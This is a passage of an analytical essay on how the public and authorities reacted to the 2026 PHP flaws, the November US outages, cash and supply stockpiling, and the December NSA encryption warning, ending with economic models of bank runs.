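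Defenders of the closures can answer that owners had to decide on 21 October, not on the 30th. Owners knew by then that the flaws were no longer secret and that attackers were already trying to use them. They also knew that a break-in can expose records permanently, while a closed site can reopen the next day, so waiting for proof of mass attacks would have meant closing too late. A capable group did later use the flaws against a government-affiliated network, the kind of target the closures were meant to protect.

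The second argument is stronger, because the owners and the public feared different things. The owners feared break-ins, and closing a site makes a break-in less likely. Their prediction therefore made itself less likely to come true, like Merton's "suicidal prophecy". The public feared an internet shutdown, which came true only in that particular sites were unavailable for a while. There was no global outage, and the closures did not force other sites to close the way one bank's hurried sales can weaken another bank.

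The defence against PHP2Shell therefore succeeded, but the closures were only a small part of the reason. The British order covered dozens of sites, while PHP runs on millions, so the closures can't explain why attackers did not break into the rest. Much better explanations are that the flaws were difficult to exploit and that the largest hosts received fixes privately, which Whittaker credits with preventing many break-ins. Closing was easiest to justify for sites that held sensitive records and had not yet installed a fix. Sites had less reason to close if they held nothing private or could have installed the fix within the hour.

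Records of break-ins at sites that stayed open without the fix could test this judgement. If attackers had broken into one in 1,000 of those sites by 30 October, the daily risk would have been about 0.01%, and the council in the example would have closed needlessly. A daily risk of 3% would have led to break-ins at nearly a quarter of the sites over the same nine days, and somebody would surely have noticed. For an ordinary site, the daily risk was probably much closer to 0.01%. It may have been far higher for a government network targeted by a skilled group, so the comparison would have to match sites by what they held. Network equipment in front of a closed site can also record attempts to reach it, which would show how many attacks the closure stopped.

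Even good records from October would miss attackers who got in quietly and have not yet used their access. The October repair was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP's developers had fixes for seven more critical flaws, including a gap in the PHP2Shell repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Owners who had taken their sites offline until they could install the first fix had therefore reopened with part of the weakness still there. Staying offline for those four weeks would have cost the council £560,000, which makes sense only if the chance of a break-in in that time was above 56%.

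## The outages of November 2026 and the stockpiling of cash and supplies

Three weeks after governments closed websites over the PHP flaws, three large American services failed within five days. Microsoft's email went down on Thursday 12 November 2026, the authorities stopped flights across the country on Friday, and customers of Chase and other banks had trouble reaching their money on Monday. Many people suspected AI, and some had already begun to buy generators, tinned food and water. Because these services had actually failed, unlike the working websites that owners switched off in October, it is harder to tell sensible preparation from panic.

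### Email, flights and banks

The first failure hit Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 software. More than 30 hours after engineers began to investigate, Microsoft still could not say when it would fully fix the problem, according to *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026).

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect was specific to the way Microsoft had set up its email service. The load was high for three ordinary reasons: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers would have handled it. As some servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed traffic, which probably put more strain on the rest. The failure therefore resembled congestion,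 although it depended on a software defect.

On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, grounded departing flights across the country for more than four hours. It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed work at a single site, where engineers were replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable. The change flooded routers across the system with more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and disrupted some radar feeds, so the FAA stopped flights for safety. In CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), sources similarly said that a network update had led to a reboot and a crash.

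The bank trouble began on the morning of Monday 16 November. *Days after Microsoft and the FAA went dark* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, had nearly 4,500 about Chase shortly after 1:30 p.m. and more than 20,000 by 2:22. Bank of America had about 2,000, and Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank about 1,000 each. These numbers are small for banks with millions of customers, and the complaints are not confirmed faults. Some complaints about the other banks may have come from customers whose payments to Chase customers had failed.

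Chase blamed a "technical issue" that was slowing some transactions and said customers still had access to their money. Customers described worse problems, including trouble with cash machines, and the bank acknowledged that some branches were affected. A bank worker wrote on Reddit that they hadn't been able to serve a single client. Stanek (2026) reports in *How you can prepare in case of another bank outage* that the disruption ended fairly quickly.

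### Was AI to blame?

None of these explanations involves a faulty AI system, and Microsoft denied that AI had caused its outage. Tangermann (2026), in *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?*, nevertheless reported widespread speculation that AI was to blame because companies had cut corners by forcing staff to use it. The article also linked to another about whether the FAA's introduction of an AI tool days before the ground stop was a coincidence. It quite likely was, since large organisations were introducing AI tools all the time and Duffy's explanation concerned cables and routers.

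A stranded traveller in Chicago wondered aloud whether the outages were an attack, in ABC News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), an Associated Press article. Another, in San Diego, said she didn't necessarily believe the government and couldn't tell what was true because so many people were saying different things.

Officials added to the confusion. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). In its list of popular stories, Fortune gave Lichtenberg's article a more alarming headline, which described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". Yet on the day the article appeared, Mullin told reporters he was 98% certain that the outages were not a cyberattack.

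The next day, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that there was no sign of an organised foreign attack. The FBI's deputy director said his agents had found no malicious activity behind any of the failures (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). The officials pointed instead to old equipment, new AI capabilities and a growing number of software repairs.

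AI may have contributed to the outages by prompting those repairs. The Washington Sun reported that bankers and the National Security Agency had told Congress that updates meant to stop AI-assisted attackers were triggering the outages. The agency's own internal network had failed that week. In Tangermann's account of that report, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), a congressional official says that AI models were finding serious weaknesses, so organisations were installing more repairs at once than their systems could handle. Betz reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026) that on 24 November the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed recent glitches at banks to urgent repairs of this kind and said that customers' money was safe.

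If this is right, fear of AI helped cause the bank outages, although the fear was among engineers and managers rather than depositors. Suppose a bank has 100 repairs to install. If it tests each one fully, each has a 0.05% chance of causing an outage, and the chance of at least one outage is about 5%. If it skips most of the testing and the risk from each repair rises to 0.5%, the chance of at least one outage rises to 39%. If six banks do this in the same month, the chance that at least one of them has an outage is about 95%. To customers, a cluster of failures like this could easily look like a coordinated attack.

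Rushing may still be the right choice. Suppose a successful attack would cost the bank 50 times as much as an outage. Installing the repairs early then makes sense if waiting to test them would raise the chance of such an attack by more than 0.7 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show why a bank could sensibly accept a fairly high risk of an outage.

The evidence for this explanation is much better for the banks than for the other two failures. Moynihan spoke on the record, although a chief executive has an obvious reason to present a glitch as a side effect of being careful. At the FAA, engineers were replacing old cables, not fixing a flaw that AI had found. Microsoft mentions planned maintenance but blames the defect. The headline that AI "caused the massive outages" is therefore too broad, and it omits the people who decided to hurry.

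### Generators, tinned food and cash

By Sunday 15 November, the warehouse chain Costco had sold out of 21 of the 26 expensive generators on its website. The count comes from David Bellinger, an analyst at Mizuho Securities quoted by Lichtenberg in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* (2026). Bellinger attributed the buying to anxiety about the Outlook outage and the ground stop, and to apocalyptic talk on social media. Demand also rose at Walmart, according to CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* (2026).

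The stockpiling began before the outages. Costco's finance chief told Bloomberg that sales of rice, water, batteries and generators had strengthened in late October, about two weeks before Microsoft's email failed. By then, Americans had read about the PHP flaws and about a British government campaign urging families to keep three days' supplies and some cash. Survival Frog, which sells emergency food and radios, reported that its sales between 27 October and 16 November were 450% higher than in earlier weeks, and that most of the buyers were new. That period includes more than two weeks before the first outage, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the outages and how much to the warnings.

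The increase was much smaller for Costco as a whole. Its American sales, excluding petrol, grew 8.1% in the four weeks to 1 November, the same rate as over the first nine weeks of its financial year. Mizuho estimated that growth reached 11–12% in the last week of October and early November, partly because of holiday shopping. The two figures are compatible, since one week at 11.5% and three at 7% average about 8.1%. The estimate suggests that many households bought a little more than usual, or that a few bought a lot. The increase doesn't resemble the one in March 2020, when American toilet paper sales on one day were 734% higher than a year earlier.

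There is even less evidence on cash. Currency in circulation averaged about $2.5 trillion in the week to 11 November, roughly 3% more than a year earlier, but that week ended before the outages began. Figures for later weeks might not show whether people stockpiled cash either. If one American household in ten took out an extra $500, the total would be about $6.5 billion, or 0.26% of the currency in circulation. Cash machines in many towns could therefore run out with little change in the national figure.

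Claims that Chase branches had run out of money appeared on blogs, including Nez's *Chase Branches Are Reportedly Out of Money Following Bank Outages* (2026). No bank, regulator or major news outlet appears to have confirmed them. Health Impact News' *America’s Crumbling Digital Infrastructure being Exposed by AI* (2026) gives a first-hand account of an empty cash machine and a long queue at the tellers, and concludes that people around the country were beginning to panic. One empty machine is very weak evidence of that, because a few cautious customers can empty one.

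### How a cash machine runs dry

Suppose a bank loads a machine with $100,000 a week for 1,000 households that usually take $80 each. Normal demand is $80,000, which leaves $20,000 to spare. If one household in ten takes $500 more than usual, demand rises to $130,000 and the machine runs out of cash.

| Households taking extra | Extra cash each | Total demand | Cash left or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
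| None | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 left |
| 40 | $500 | $100,000 | none left |
| 100 | $500 | $130,000 | $30,000 missing |
| 1,000 | $120 | $200,000 | $100,000 missing |

If the 100 cautious households all come on the first day, the machine is empty by the middle of the fifth day. The $30,000 shortfall equals what 375 households usually withdraw in a week, and most of those households were not worried. They find the machine empty a few days after reading that AI might bring down the banks.

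Those 375 households may try the next machine. If it also has $20,000 to spare, it can't meet the $30,000 they want, and 125 of them will have to try a third machine, which can serve them all. Without further fear, the shortage ends there. But if more than 40 of the 375 withdraw an extra $500 the following week, the first machine runs out of cash again, even if the original 100 have all the cash they want. A false belief about the bank can spread this way because each new group of customers sees real evidence that seems to support it.

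The bank has lost nothing, because it has only exchanged deposits for banknotes. One extra delivery of $30,000 would have served everybody. Spreading out the withdrawals would also work. If all 1,000 households built up a reserve of $120 over ten weeks, demand would be $92,000 a week and the machine would never run out of cash.

An outage makes such a shortage more likely, because customers who couldn't withdraw money on Monday may all come on Tuesday, and some will take extra in case it happens again. It also makes a shortage harder to recognise, because a machine that has lost its connection, like an empty one, gives customers no cash.

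### Petrol shortages in 2021

Drivers emptied petrol stations in much the same way in 2021, first in the United States and then in Britain, and better figures are available for those episodes.

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast, discovered that criminals had locked some of its business computers. It shut the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it on 12 May. GasBuddy, a company that tracks fuel sales, estimated that on 10 May Americans bought 20% more petrol than a week earlier, and that people in Florida, Georgia, Virginia and the Carolinas bought 40% more. At the peak, more than 16,000 stations had no fuel, and thousands were still empty a week after the pipeline restarted.

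Here the supply really had fallen, so drivers caused only part of the shortage. Suppose a station has enough petrol for five normal days and the shutdown halves its deliveries. With normal demand, the petrol lasts ten days. With demand up 40%, it lasts about five and a half, roughly as long as the pipeline was shut. Since fuel then took days to travel north, the extra buying could empty a station that would otherwise not have run out.

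Britain's fuel shortage in September 2021 came closer to being purely self-fulfilling. On 23 September, news outlets reported that BP had told the government it would have to limit deliveries because it lacked tanker drivers. Fewer than 100 of its roughly 1,200 stations were short of any fuel, and the country's refineries had plenty. Motorists rushed to fill their tanks. By Sunday 26 September, about two-thirds of Britain's nearly 5,500 independent stations were empty, according to the Petrol Retailers Association, which represents them. By Wednesday the share had fallen to 27%, although shortages lasted longer around London. Soldiers began driving tankers on 4 October.

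The Office for National Statistics later found that fuel sales for all of September were only 2.9% higher than in August, which is less than one extra day's sales. The stations ran out because people who would have bought petrol over the next fortnight bought it within a few days.

This also helps to explain why petrol panics end. If drivers use half a tank a week, usually refill when a quarter of a tank is left, and all fill up over the same two days, demand is about two and a half times normal. Sales then drop below normal until drivers have used some of the extra petrol. Cash has no such limit, because a frightened customer can withdraw a whole balance. But banknotes are easier to supply than petrol, and the Fed could provide far more than the cash machines can hold, provided that lorries can reach them.

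### When the outage is real but the explanation is wrong

A household deciding how much cash to keep for the next outage mainly needs to know how long the outage might last. The cause hardly matters, whether it is a bad cable, a rushed repair or an AI-assisted attack. Stanek quotes a New York Times report that experts expected disruptions to continue for several months or longer, so keeping a little cash was reasonable in November 2026 even for someone who was completely wrong about the cause.

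People's beliefs about the cause matter much more when they decide whether to withdraw everything. If each of the 1,000 households in the example spends $40 a day and prepares for a three-day outage, together they need $120,000. Suppose 50 of them believe AI is altering the bank's records, and each has $8,000 in savings. Three days' cash won't protect them from that, so they try to withdraw all $400,000. Their mistaken belief leads them to demand more than three times what all the other households need. The belief might also spread to customers of other banks, because a program that can rewrite one bank's records could presumably rewrite another's.

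Moynihan's explanation gives customers good reason to prepare for more short outages, but no reason to empty their accounts. A denial that an attack took place is less useful, because even people who believe it still don't know whether there will be another outage next week.

The wrong explanation could also lead managers and politicians to choose the wrong remedy. Anyone who thinks attackers caused the outages will want banks to install repairs sooner. If rushed repairs were the cause, installing them sooner would produce more outages, which would look like more evidence of an attack. Mullin told the House committee that the government would ask companies to share more information about big repairs before installing them, which better fits the banks' explanation.

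## The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, just over two weeks after the trouble at Chase, the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. Every bank relies on encryption, which scrambles information so that only the intended recipient can read it. Officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But they did not say which systems the discoveries affected, so depositors couldn't tell whether their bank used one.

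### What encryption does for a bank

When a customer opens a banking app, the phone and the bank set up a secret number, called a key, and use it to scramble everything they send each other. Cryptography, the mathematics behind this scrambling, also provides digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The phone uses a signature to check that it has reached the real bank and not a thief's copy. Banks use signatures to check that payment instructions and software updates are genuine.

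The hard part is agreeing on a key while somebody may be listening. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on two prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to work out from their product. Suppose a bank chooses the primes 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and tells everybody to cube the number they want to send. To send 4, a phone cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The bank uses the two primes to calculate a private number, 7. It then raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves the original 4 as the remainder.

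An eavesdropper who splits 33 into 3 and 11 can also calculate the 7. Splitting 33 is easy, but real systems use products of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can split in a useful time on today's computers. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates in a fundamentally different way, could do it quickly. It could also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common method.

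Post-quantum cryptography replaces these methods with others that should resist both ordinary and quantum computers. It runs on ordinary phones and servers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standards for it, some based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot seems very hard for any computer.

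If someone broke a bank's encryption, the bank would still have good loans and records of who owned what. But it could no longer reliably tell customers from thieves online, and it might have to close its app and website until engineers replaced the broken method. As after a cyberattack, fear of being locked out would give depositors a reason to run.

### The announcements of 2 and 3 December

People in computer security were already nervous. A few days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had published research in which a powerful model found a possible line of attack on lattice cryptography, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Before publishing, Anthropic had shown the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The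 research did not concern RSA itself, which lattice cryptography is intended to replace.

On Wednesday 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of America's classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI companies had privately warned the government. The NSA said that the companies' discoveries, together with existing concern about quantum computers, were a "significant threat". It also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

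The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Many readers must have found this odd, since operators had to act immediately.

Both statements can be true, because upgrades are slow and some secrets must be kept for years. Suppose an organisation needs five years to replace its encryption, and its data must stay secret for ten years. Data it sends just before finishing the upgrade must still be unreadable 15 years from now. If someone might break the old encryption within 15 years, the organisation should start today, even if nobody can break it this year. The official timetables are similarly long. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gave agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

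The theft of encrypted data today is also a poor reason for a depositor to withdraw cash. A thief who decrypts a 2026 banking session in 2036 will learn what the customer bought, but the password should no longer work. Withdrawing the money would not recover the data.

Late on Wednesday, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly backed the government in what The New Indian Express' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) calls a rare joint statement. The companies addressed organisations in general, a wider audience than the people who run military networks, whom the NSA had addressed. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was blunter: "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it."

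The Bank of England told lenders the same day to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on Thursday that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed with the American assessment and already had a timetable that set targets of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest. German authorities also called for a faster transition.

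The British message was the most useful for ordinary people because it included something they could do. The spokesperson said in The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn* that banks and phone makers would change the encryption, and that "the best thing the public can do is keep their devices up to date."

### What officials withheld

The government did not disclose what the companies had discovered, which companies they were, or which systems were affected. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research. The NSA mentioned several companies and still recommended the lattice-based standards, which suggests that it had other discoveries in mind or did not think Anthropic's result was serious enough to change its guidance.

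The guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA had never approved these methods for national security systems, and the document contains no claim that anyone had broken or weakened them. The list may have been a hint about the discoveries, or the methods may simply have been overdue for removal.

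The guidance also allowed a longer version of RSA, with numbers of about 925 digits, as a stopgap on systems that could not yet be upgraded. An agency that believed AI had broken RSA altogether would be unlikely to allow this, though longer numbers might still resist an attack that worked on shorter ones.

Some of the coverage was less careful. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) overstated discoveries that "impact the security" of some systems. The article itself was more accurate, noting that no AI company had announced a way to crack RSA, despite days of speculation, and that the NSA's wording left room for discoveries the public had not heard about.

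### Advice to open a second bank account

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told BBC radio that he had two bank accounts and that others should consider doing the same, in case a cyberattack or a technical failure cut them off from their money. His advice followed an attack in late November that had taken Britain's online pension and benefit services offline. YAC News' *AI minister suggests second bank accounts as outages hit banking* (2026) dates the interview to 2 December. The programme airs in the morning, so if that date is right, Narayan spoke some hours before the NSA did. By Thursday, though, both stories were in the British news, and a reader could easily have taken his advice as a response to the encryption warning.

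Narayan also told listeners not to worry about British banks, which he called "some of the best protected institutions globally", according to *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* (Woollacott, 2026). *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office then described his suggestion of a second account as a personal view. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, had made a similar point to The Times in November. He asked people to think about whether they had more than one account and could manage if their only provider went down. His agency had recorded more cyber incidents in October than in all but one month of the previous five years.

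The advice was sensible for ordinary outages. Between January 2023 and February 2025, nine of Britain's largest banks and building societies had at least 158 IT failures totalling 803 hours, according to figures they gave a parliamentary committee. That is about 89 hours for each bank in 26 months, or just under 0.5% of the time. If two banks failed independently, a customer of both would have been unable to use either account for only about 25 minutes over the whole period.

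But banks often depend on the same suppliers. On the morning of 20 October a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted Revolut, HSBC, Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. One person who banked with both Lloyds and Revolut reported having no access to money. Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland belong to the same group, so having accounts with two of them offers even less protection. In July 2022 a mistake during a network upgrade at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, stopped debit cards from working across the country, whichever bank had issued them.

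If a tenth of each bank's outage time comes from a supplier that both use, the time without either account rises from 25 minutes to about nine hours, nearly all of it due to the shared supplier. These figures are rough, because many failures stop only some services and the true share is unknown. They show that a customer gains much more from choosing a second bank with different suppliers than from choosing one at random. But customers can seldom find out which cloud company a bank uses, and some who rely on basic accounts have no legal right to a second one.

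A second account gives little protection against the danger the NSA described. If somebody broke an encryption method that most banks used, both accounts would be exposed. Some cash at home would help more, and the British government was already recommending it through Be Ready, the preparedness campaign it launched on 22 October.

Opening a second account is also unlikely to start a run. The money stays in the banking system, and transfers between banks partly offset each other. Narayan set no deadline, so nobody had to hurry. The main risk was what people inferred from the advice. A listener who had never considered losing access to an account now knew that a minister had considered it, and that other listeners had heard the same thing.

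### Why cryptocurrencies fell

Cryptocurrency prices fell on Thursday 3 December. *'Don't panic': Cryptography experts urge action, not alarm, over AI warnings* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes this to the technology companies' warning but does not give the size of the fall. The size matters because bitcoin often moves a few per cent in a day without any clear cause, whereas a 20% fall would have been a sign of real alarm.

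Digital currencies depend on encryption more directly than bank accounts do. Anyone who can produce the right digital signature can spend a bitcoin. If attackers learned to forge signatures, they could spend other people's coins, and no bank or insurer would have to give the money back. A bank that discovers a forged payment can often block or reverse it, and may have to refund the customer. Cryptocurrencies use some of the methods that the NSA told operators to remove.

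Even a small doubt can therefore move the price. Suppose traders think a coin will be worth $100 if its signatures remain secure and nothing if somebody forges them before an upgrade. If they raise their estimate of the chance of forgery from 1% to 4%, the coin's value falls from $99 to $96, even though they still think the encryption will very likely hold. An insured bank deposit of $100 is still worth $100 after the same news.

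Upgrading is also harder for a digital currency. A bank's managers can order its engineers to change the encryption. Bitcoin has no managers, so its users would have to agree on a new method and then move their own coins to it. People who had lost their passwords could not move theirs.

Some holders may have sold because they expected others to sell, even if they thought the encryption was sound. That expectation can be self-fulfilling, but the selling does not make signatures easier to forge. A fall caused this way can also reverse quickly, as bitcoin's did after the Binance theft.

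### How much cash Britons took out

Reports of British cash withdrawals give several figures that measure different things. One is that people have withdrawn £225 million more than expected since the Be Ready campaign began. It appears in 中财网's *AI网络恐慌升级 银行加密危机来临 现金储备成避险关键* (2026), a short article dated 6 December on a Chinese financial news site. The article gives no source for the figure and no end date for the count, which can cover at most about six weeks, from 22 October to early December. The article covers much the same material as *Does the AI panic mean it’s time to stash cash* (Barrett, 2026), a Financial Times column, and is probably a summary of it. It is unclear who first calculated the £225 million or what level of withdrawals they had expected.

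The £225 million is a small sum, about £4 per adult in Britain, which is roughly what the average adult withdraws from cash machines in a day. LINK (2025), the company that runs the national cash machine network, reports that adults withdrew £79.5 billion from the machines in 2024, or £1,424 each, which implies about 56 million adults.

LINK's figures for this autumn, reported in *Британцы запасаются наличными после призыва властей готовиться к кризису* (2026) on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, make it believable. For most of 2026, Britons had been withdrawing less cash than a year earlier, and the total for the year was down 4.6%. In the week of 2–8 November they withdrew £1.46 billion, slightly more than in the same week of 2025 and the first such increase of the year. If withdrawals had stayed 4.6% down, that week's total would have been about £70 million lower. An extra £70 million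 a week would produce an excess of £225 million in a little over three weeks.

The Bank of England's count of cash in circulation gives a larger figure. Ma (2026), in *British households are hoarding emergency supplies and more than $900 million*, citing Bloomberg, estimated that Britons had hoarded up to £700 million in additional cash in five weeks, or about £12.50 per adult. Total cash in circulation rose by £1.5 billion, the biggest increase since 2014. People always take out more cash as Christmas approaches, but the pace was about double that of the three previous years, so roughly half of the rise was unusual.

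The £700 million figure can be correct even though withdrawals barely rose. Someone who withdraws the usual £100 and keeps £20 of it in a drawer does not add to withdrawals, but that £20 is not spent in a shop that would then deposit it at a bank. Banks can also raise the amount in circulation by ordering more notes for their cash machines.

In a YouGov survey, 30% of Britons had emergency supplies, and 53% of those had included cash, so about one adult in six kept emergency cash. If they alone had hoarded the £700 million, each would have held about £80, enough for a few days' food and transport during an outage, the event the campaign had asked people to prepare for.

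People followed the advice on food too. Grant Fitzner, chief economist of the Office for National Statistics, said supermarkets had told his office that the campaign boosted sales of tinned food and long-life milk. Food sales rose 0.8% in October, but clothing sales rose 1.5%, so people were not shopping only to prepare for emergencies.

None of the reports on these withdrawals mentions a run on a British bank. Even £700 million is less than 0.1% of British households' bank deposits. Swedbank's Latvian customers withdrew a far larger share of their deposits in 2011 without endangering the bank.

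Most of these figures end a week before the encryption warning, so they can't show how people reacted to it either. They reflect the campaign, the cyberattacks of October and the outages of November. Only the £225 million might include a few days of December. Barrett's column, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash* (2026), describes an "AI-induced cyberpanic" and friends who had bought a generator or stored water and tinned food in a shed. The LINK and Bank of England figures for the week after 2 December would be better evidence, compared with late November and with the same week in earlier years.

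### Was the warning too vague?

Critics thought the messages were alarming and hard to act on. Tangermann wrote that the industry and the agencies were struggling to send a unified message. Anthropic's earlier announcement had annoyed security experts, who pointed out that quantum computers were years away from practical use and that RSA was unaffected. Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed*, described the NSA's statement as one of several developments that had caused "alarm and consternation" among security specialists. Depositors had little chance of understanding the warning if specialists were unsure what it meant.

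Martin Moloney of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, added to the unease on Thursday when he told a banking conference that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to" in protecting banks. He also said that making banks hold more capital was not necessarily the right answer to cyberattacks. He was frank and probably right, since capital protects a bank against losses on its loans but does not restore customers' access to their accounts. An anxious depositor could still have taken his remarks to mean that nobody knew how to protect the banks.

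The first argument for saying little is that details can help attackers. The leak of the PHP flaws in October had shown that attackers can start using a hint within hours. Engineers can repair a web server in days, but replacing encryption takes years, so a detailed announcement in December 2026 would have given attackers much longer to exploit what they learned.

Many organisations were badly prepared, which was a reason for officials to warn them publicly rather than say nothing. At a conference on post-quantum cryptography in Amsterdam on Thursday, a speaker asked whose organisation had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody in the audience raised a hand, although they had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Switzerland's financial regulator cited a survey that found financial firms without action plans. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting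 Group estimated that the transition would cost 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. He called it "a silent upgrade", which boards find hard to justify because it brings no visible benefit. HSBC's head of quantum security said the bank was already taking the steps the NSA recommended and would use the warning to speed them up. Some of the conference's speakers worked for firms that sell advice on such upgrades and so had an interest in urgency, which makes the audience's response stronger evidence than the speakers' claims.

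The vagueness did engineers little harm, because the remedy was to move to the NIST standards whichever of the older methods the discoveries affected. The exception would be a serious weakness in the lattice-based standards themselves, and nothing in the NSA's guidance suggested one.

Depositors lost more from the NSA's silence, because they wanted to know whether the discoveries affected their bank. The government could have answered that question without describing any attack, and if the answer was no, saying so would have calmed people. But if officials deny a risk to banks whenever they truthfully can, everyone will infer from their silence at other times that the risk exists. An agency that wants to keep such a risk secret therefore has to refuse to answer even when the answer is no. This is a reasonable defence of the NSA, but it also means that depositors can't learn from its silence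 whether their bank is at risk.

Urgent language could also have done harm by making engineers rush. The bank outages of November seem to have come partly from repairs that banks installed in a hurry, and replacing encryption affects nearly every system a bank has. Michael Osborne of IBM told the Amsterdam conference that organisations have to set up the new methods and practise switching between them, even though this is painful and costly. The official deadlines allow several years for the work, but bank managers who remembered only the word "immediately" might not use that time.

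## How authorities can warn of a technical risk without starting a run

An authority that learns of a dangerous fault in a bank's software has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Critics found the NSA's encryption warning both alarming and vague. But a clearer warning isn't necessarily safer, because depositors react partly to what they learn from it and partly to knowing that everyone else has read it too.

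### Why people give public news extra weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, describe people who want to judge a situation correctly but also want to act much as others do. Each person has a private impression and has read the same public bulletin. If they cared only about being right, they would weigh the two by their precision, which is one divided by the square of the typical error. Wanting to match others leads them to give the bulletin more weight, because it shapes everyone else's decisions too.

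Suppose private impressions are typically off by 0.1 and the bulletin by 0.5. Their precisions are then 100 and 4, so the most accurate estimate would give the bulletin about 4% of the weight. If matching others matters three times as much as being right, people rationally give it 14%, and its error pushes everyone in the same direction. By Morris and Shin's formulas, the average squared error is 22% larger than with no bulletin. If the bulletin were as accurate as the private impressions, the average squared error would be about a third smaller than with no bulletin.

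Statisticians have faced this problem too. Morris and Shin mention that Australia began publishing its trade figures quarterly instead of monthly, because errors in the monthly figures were moving markets too much.

The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model supports openness. In the model, making public news more accurate does harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the public news. That is rarely true of depositors, who usually know almost nothing about their bank's software. The greater danger is that an accurate announcement gives them all the same expectation of what the others will do.

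### When accurate news makes a run possible

In the threshold model, small private errors leave a single run threshold. It was 0.7 when leaving paid 0.7 and waiting in a failed bank paid nothing. In *Speculative Attacks*, Heinemann and Illing (2000) proved that a similar model of currency attacks still has a single outcome even if everyone can see something irrelevant, such as sunspots. A public report about the bank's strength is different because it is relevant.

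Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, give the condition under which such a report brings back two possible outcomes:

precision of public report / √(precision of private impressions) > √(2π) ≈ 2.51

If private impressions are typically out by 0.1, their precision is 100, and its square root is 10. A public report that is typically out by 0.5 has a precision of 4. Dividing 4 by 10 gives a ratio of 0.4, so there is still one threshold. If the report is typically out by only 0.1, its precision is 100 and the ratio is 10, so there can be two thresholds. A second threshold becomes possible when the report's typical error falls to about 0.2, which is still twice the error of people's own impressions.

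The number 2.51 comes from the equation for the run threshold. Call the threshold T, the ratio above R, and the strength given in the report z. Then

Φ⁻¹(T) − R × T = k − R × z

where k is a constant that depends on the payments and the precisions. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, and its slope is never less than √(2π). If R is smaller than that, the left side always rises with T, so only one threshold fits. If R is larger, the left side falls over part of its range, and several thresholds can fit the same report.

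| Strength given in the report | Run threshold if the report is typically out by 0.5 | Run threshold if it is typically out by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0 |

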